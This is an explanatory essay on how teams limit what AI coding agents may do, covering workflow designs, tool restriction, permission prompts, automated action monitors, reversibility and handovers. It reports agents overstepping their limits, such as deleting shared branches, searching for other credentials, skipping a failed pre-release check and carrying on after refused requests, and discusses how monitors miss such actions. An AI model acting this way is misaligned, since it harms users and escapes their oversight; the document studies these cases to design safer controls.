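Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of such routes, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a codebase), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent hit a login error and started searching for other credentials. An agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a pre-release check failed, an agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

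These agents looked elsewhere and tried another tool, as GitHub Next recommends. A team therefore has to arrange the work so that the agent can try some routes and not others, because choosing a more resourceful model can't remove unwanted improvisation alone.

### Fixed workflow or open loop

A team can set an agent's latitude separately for each kind of task and revise it as evidence accumulates. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that uses three designs to handle tens of thousands of incidents a month in Microsoft's cloud network.

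| Design | How the work proceeds | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The agent investigates freely within a set scope, and people approve any changes | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | The steps are fixed, but a model interprets or classifies information at some of them | 1,000–5,000 |
| Fixed | Ordinary code does everything | None |

Every new kind of incident starts in an open loop. A procedure can become hybrid after at least ten successful runs without a safety violation, if at least 90% of runs follow the same sequence of actions. It can become fixed after at least fifty successful hybrid runs, further tests and a human review of its logic. If it later fails, the system moves it back automatically. After the firmware update, the broken procedure became hybrid so that a model could read the new format, then became fixed again after a series of clean runs.

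Over eight months, the share of runs with fixed procedures rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid and 25% remained open loops. The agents' cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the saving. A team whose incidents seldom recur would save less.

Malik ties latitude to a procedure's track record rather than to the model's ability. The principle is sound, but these thresholds are too low for risky actions. Ten successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%, and fifty with nearly 6%. Malik also argues that fixed procedures are safer because people can verify and reproduce them. They are easier to check, but a fixed procedure with an undetected mistake will repeat it every time.

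The shop could use a hybrid design in which a model matches the column headings, while ordinary code compares each price with last week's and loads the file. In the FRAM model, the analyst should treat "to match column headings" and "to load prices" as separate functions. The matching function needs its own profile, but the loading function can keep the default assumption of stability as long as its Inputs stay within the range the code was built for.

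### Which tools the agent has

Taking away tools seems an obvious way to reduce an agent's latitude. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (July 2026), Yang, Yu and Desell tested how restricting tools affected Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They compared three sets of tools: the usual set, a command line with tools for reading but not editing files, and a single tool for running Python and command-line code. With each set, the agents attempted each of 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs three times.

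The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Task | Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | None | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, and the only clear effects on cost were the two largest savings. On repairs, Claude Code had to write a script for each edit and produced 40% more output. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one version of the agent usually failed. Codex saved money partly by combining several lookups in one script.

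The single tool in Yang and colleagues' study could run any program, so agents restricted to it lost some convenient tools but hardly any abilities. Yang and colleagues also switched off all permission prompts. Their result therefore shows how the form of the tools affects cost, but not how an agent's success would change if a team narrowed what it can do.

The number of tools is a poor measure of latitude. An agent with one tool that runs any code has far more latitude than an agent with twenty tools that each read a different report. To restrict the shop's agent, the team could replace its database access with a tool that proposes a new price for one existing product. The agent could still propose a wrong price, but it could not delete the catalogue. The team would have to test whether the agent could still handle most exceptions.

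### Permissions and approval prompts

An agent's latitude depends on which tools it has and what its permissions let it do without asking. Many coding agents ask a person to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. A high rate is expected when most commands are harmless, but when the company planted dangerous commands in an experiment, people approved most of those too.

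Users report this habit themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% becoming less careful over time, and 21% approving by default. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants had used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

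Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help, because it may show the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

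People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Attention may not explain the whole gap, since plans may be worse than commands or involve more matters of taste. Still, asking someone to approve a plan often changes what the agent does next, which asking about each command seldom does.

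Another option is to have a second model check the commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. These commands were clearly dangerous, and real cases are harder. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had exceeded what users wanted, the check missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

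Most of the misses Anthropic examined occurred because the check detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a code change, for example, doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings and may have been doing different work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

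Permissions work better when they have a narrow scope. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a standing approval applied only within a stated boundary, whereas an ordinary one allowed any use of the tool. But even a narrow permission may be broader than the task. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The shop should therefore tell its agent which records it may change and which of those it needs to change tonight.

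### Watching instead of approving

With experience, many people stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the share of sessions without any manual approval roughly doubled with experience, to over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone interrupts it.)

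Anthropic's researchers plausibly take this as a sign of active monitoring, but an agent that never waits for approval also does more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while a typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. Nobody can watch closely for hours, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

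### Actions that someone can undo

Such actions seem to be rare. The same study classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would make about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to consider each carefully. But the 0.8% is a model's estimate, and about half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes it easy to restore earlier work. The estimate also treats each call separately, so it misses cases where several reversible steps add up to something nobody can undo.

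Claude Code's automated check lets the agent freely edit files within a project because of version control. It also allows searches and other read-only actions. The check examines actions that could do more harm, such as shell commands and changes outside the project.

A FRAM model helps identify when an action stops being reversible, which is often when another function uses the Output. The shop can restore last week's prices in seconds until a customer orders at the new ones. If the agent loads prices at night and the shop publishes them at nine in the morning, staff have time to correct any errors. Teams can create similar delays elsewhere by having an agent draft an email without sending it, or move a file to a folder that the system empties after 30 days.

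Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether someone can undo the action, and how. People could then give most of their attention to requests for actions with lasting consequences.

### Error messages that help an agent recover

When something goes wrong, the agent's next step depends heavily on what it reads. GitHub Next describes agents recovering by correcting and resubmitting a rejected request, searching for a file or page that has moved, or finding the information they need in a response that is technically an error. It therefore recommends explaining in detail why a request is invalid, identifying files and other resources clearly, and reporting partial success.

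The table applies this advice to the shop. The last two rows cover situations in which trying another route could do harm.

| What happened | Unhelpful message | Helpful message |
|---|---|---|
| A date has the wrong format | Invalid request | The date must be in the form 2026-12-05. Nothing was saved. |
| A price list has moved | File not found | List 318 is now in the December folder. |
| Some records failed | Import failed | 197 of 200 prices were saved. Rows 14, 52 and 90 have no product code. |
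| The connection broke during a payment | Timeout | Payment 552 may have gone through. Check its status before trying again. |
| The agent asked for customer records | Access denied | This task must not use customer records from any source. Ask the data team if you need them. |

Recovering from errors seems to matter a great deal for completing the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so better error messages would not necessarily raise the completion rate from about 20% to 60%. But the figures suggest that a single unresolved error is often enough to make a run fail.

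How the message is presented also affects what the agent does. In three studies with 13 open models, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that agents could respond differently to the same feedback depending on where it appeared and how much of the failed exchange they could still see. Adding guidance on what to do next often helped. The complete system improved results in two evaluations but made no measurable difference in a third, and no arrangement was best for every model. A team should therefore test its messages with its own agent.

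These studies did not establish when an agent can safely repeat an action that changes something. If the connection breaks after a supplier has received a payment, an agent that sends it again may pay twice. The payment system can prevent this by giving each payment an identifier and refusing to process the same identifier twice.

GitHub Next's advice also needs an exception for refusals. An agent has good reason to look for another route after a fault, but whoever refuses a request may mean to rule out every route. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had denied an agent several requests. The agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to refuse either one action, such as reading a password file, or anything that would require the password.

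Claude Code partly addresses this problem. When the automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. An agent may still misjudge what counts as getting around it, so the tools should also enforce important limits.

### When and to whom the agent hands over

Some exceptions need a person, and ImpasseBench showed that giving agents a clear way to ask for one reduces both futile attempts and undesired requests. The team must also decide what triggers the handover. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, and ends the session if no user is present. Anthropic reports no comparison with other thresholds, so a team should treat these as a starting point.

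Agents also stop on their own. In the study of Claude Code's use, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a request (13%) and to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

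Many of these interruptions come from upstream variability, such as a vague request or a permission that nobody arranged. A team that counts the reasons for its own handovers can remove some of the causes without giving the agent more latitude. If the shop's agent asks every week whether a supplier's prices include tax, somebody should add the answer to the agent's instructions.

The person who receives the handover needs time, access to the system and the authority to decide. In the FRAM model, the handover is an Output of the agent's function and an Input to the function "to resolve exceptions", which needs a person's time as a Resource. If nobody is working at night, the agent needs a safe way to wait. The shop's agent could keep the old prices for the products in doubt and load the new prices for the rest.

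### Who may widen or narrow the limits

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether letting people write the rules for an agent they supervise gives them control over it. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

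One group of participants approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. In the second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant, and 54% of unwanted actions were blocked. Participants in the third group wrote their own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked 40%.

The rules gave little protection because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. Participants then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked them about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully random. Professionals who know the work may also write firmer rules.

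A team can avoid this weakness by deciding the clear cases in advance and using "ask" only for those that depend on circumstances. The shop might always let the agent correct product descriptions, never let it delete a supplier, and require approval for any price change of more than 20%.

Anyone who sees the agent doing harm should be able to restrict its latitude at once, as Malik's system does automatically when a procedure fails. Widening its latitude should take longer, because it may harm people who weren't involved in the decision. The engineer who wants to finish tonight is badly placed to judge the risk to the customer service team. A named person should therefore decide, after hearing from those who use the Output, and set a date for reviewing the decision.

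Repeated approvals are weak evidence for widening an agent's limits. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may approve actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a tool that derives standing permissions from frequent approvals should only suggest them. The agent also should not change its own limits, and Claude Code's automated check blocks this by default. After any change to the limits, the team should keep comparing the agent's behaviour with the original baseline.

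### Fifty exceptions under three designs

The best choice also depends on how much work a mistake creates. Suppose the shop's price lists produce 50 exceptions a month. A person needs half an hour to resolve one. If the agent gets one wrong, a person needs five hours to repair the damage, because customers have already ordered at the wrong price.

A fixed workflow hands over all 50. A free agent hands over none but mishandles 10. A bounded agent, which can match columns and find missing files but must ask about unusual prices, hands over 18, mishandles 2 and resolves the other 30. The total time is

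hours = 0.5 × (exceptions handed over) + (repair time) × (exceptions mishandled)

Now suppose the shop starts publishing its prices at nine in the morning, after a quick check. Staff catch the mistakes before any customer sees them, and a repair takes one hour.

| Design | Handed over | Mishandled | Hours at five per repair | Hours at one per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
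| Free agent | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Bounded agent | 18 | 2 | 19 | 11 |

The free agent goes from worst to best, although it makes as many mistakes as before. With these numbers, it is the best choice when a repair takes less than about 1 hour 8 minutes. The bounded agent is best from that point up to eight hours, and the fixed workflow is best for longer repairs. A team can therefore give its agent more latitude if it makes the agent's actions easier to undo.

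Some repairs take longer than others even within one job, so the shop can use different designs for different exceptions. Suppose 40 of the exceptions concern product descriptions, which take an hour to repair, and 10 concern prices, which now take 20 hours because the shop has gone back to publishing them immediately. If the free agent mishandles a fifth of each kind, letting it handle only the descriptions leads to 8 hours of repairs, and handing the prices to a person takes another 5. The total is 13 hours, compared with 25 for the fixed workflow and 48 for the free agent. The bounded agent would take almost 19 hours if its mistakes were spread evenly.

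The calculation leaves out harm that no amount of work can repair, such as a leak of customers' data. The team should rule out actions that could cause such harm, regardless of the hours calculated. The calculation also treats every handover only as a drawback, although people need some handovers to stay in practice.

The number of mistakes is the hardest figure to estimate. If the bounded agent mishandles 2 of 50 exceptions in a trial, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, or about seven in 50. At that rate, with five hours per repair, the monthly total would be 44 hours, far more than the fixed workflow needs. The shop could start by letting the agent handle descriptions, where more errors than expected would do little damage. Meanwhile, the agent could propose answers for the price exceptions without applying them, and staff could count how many were right.
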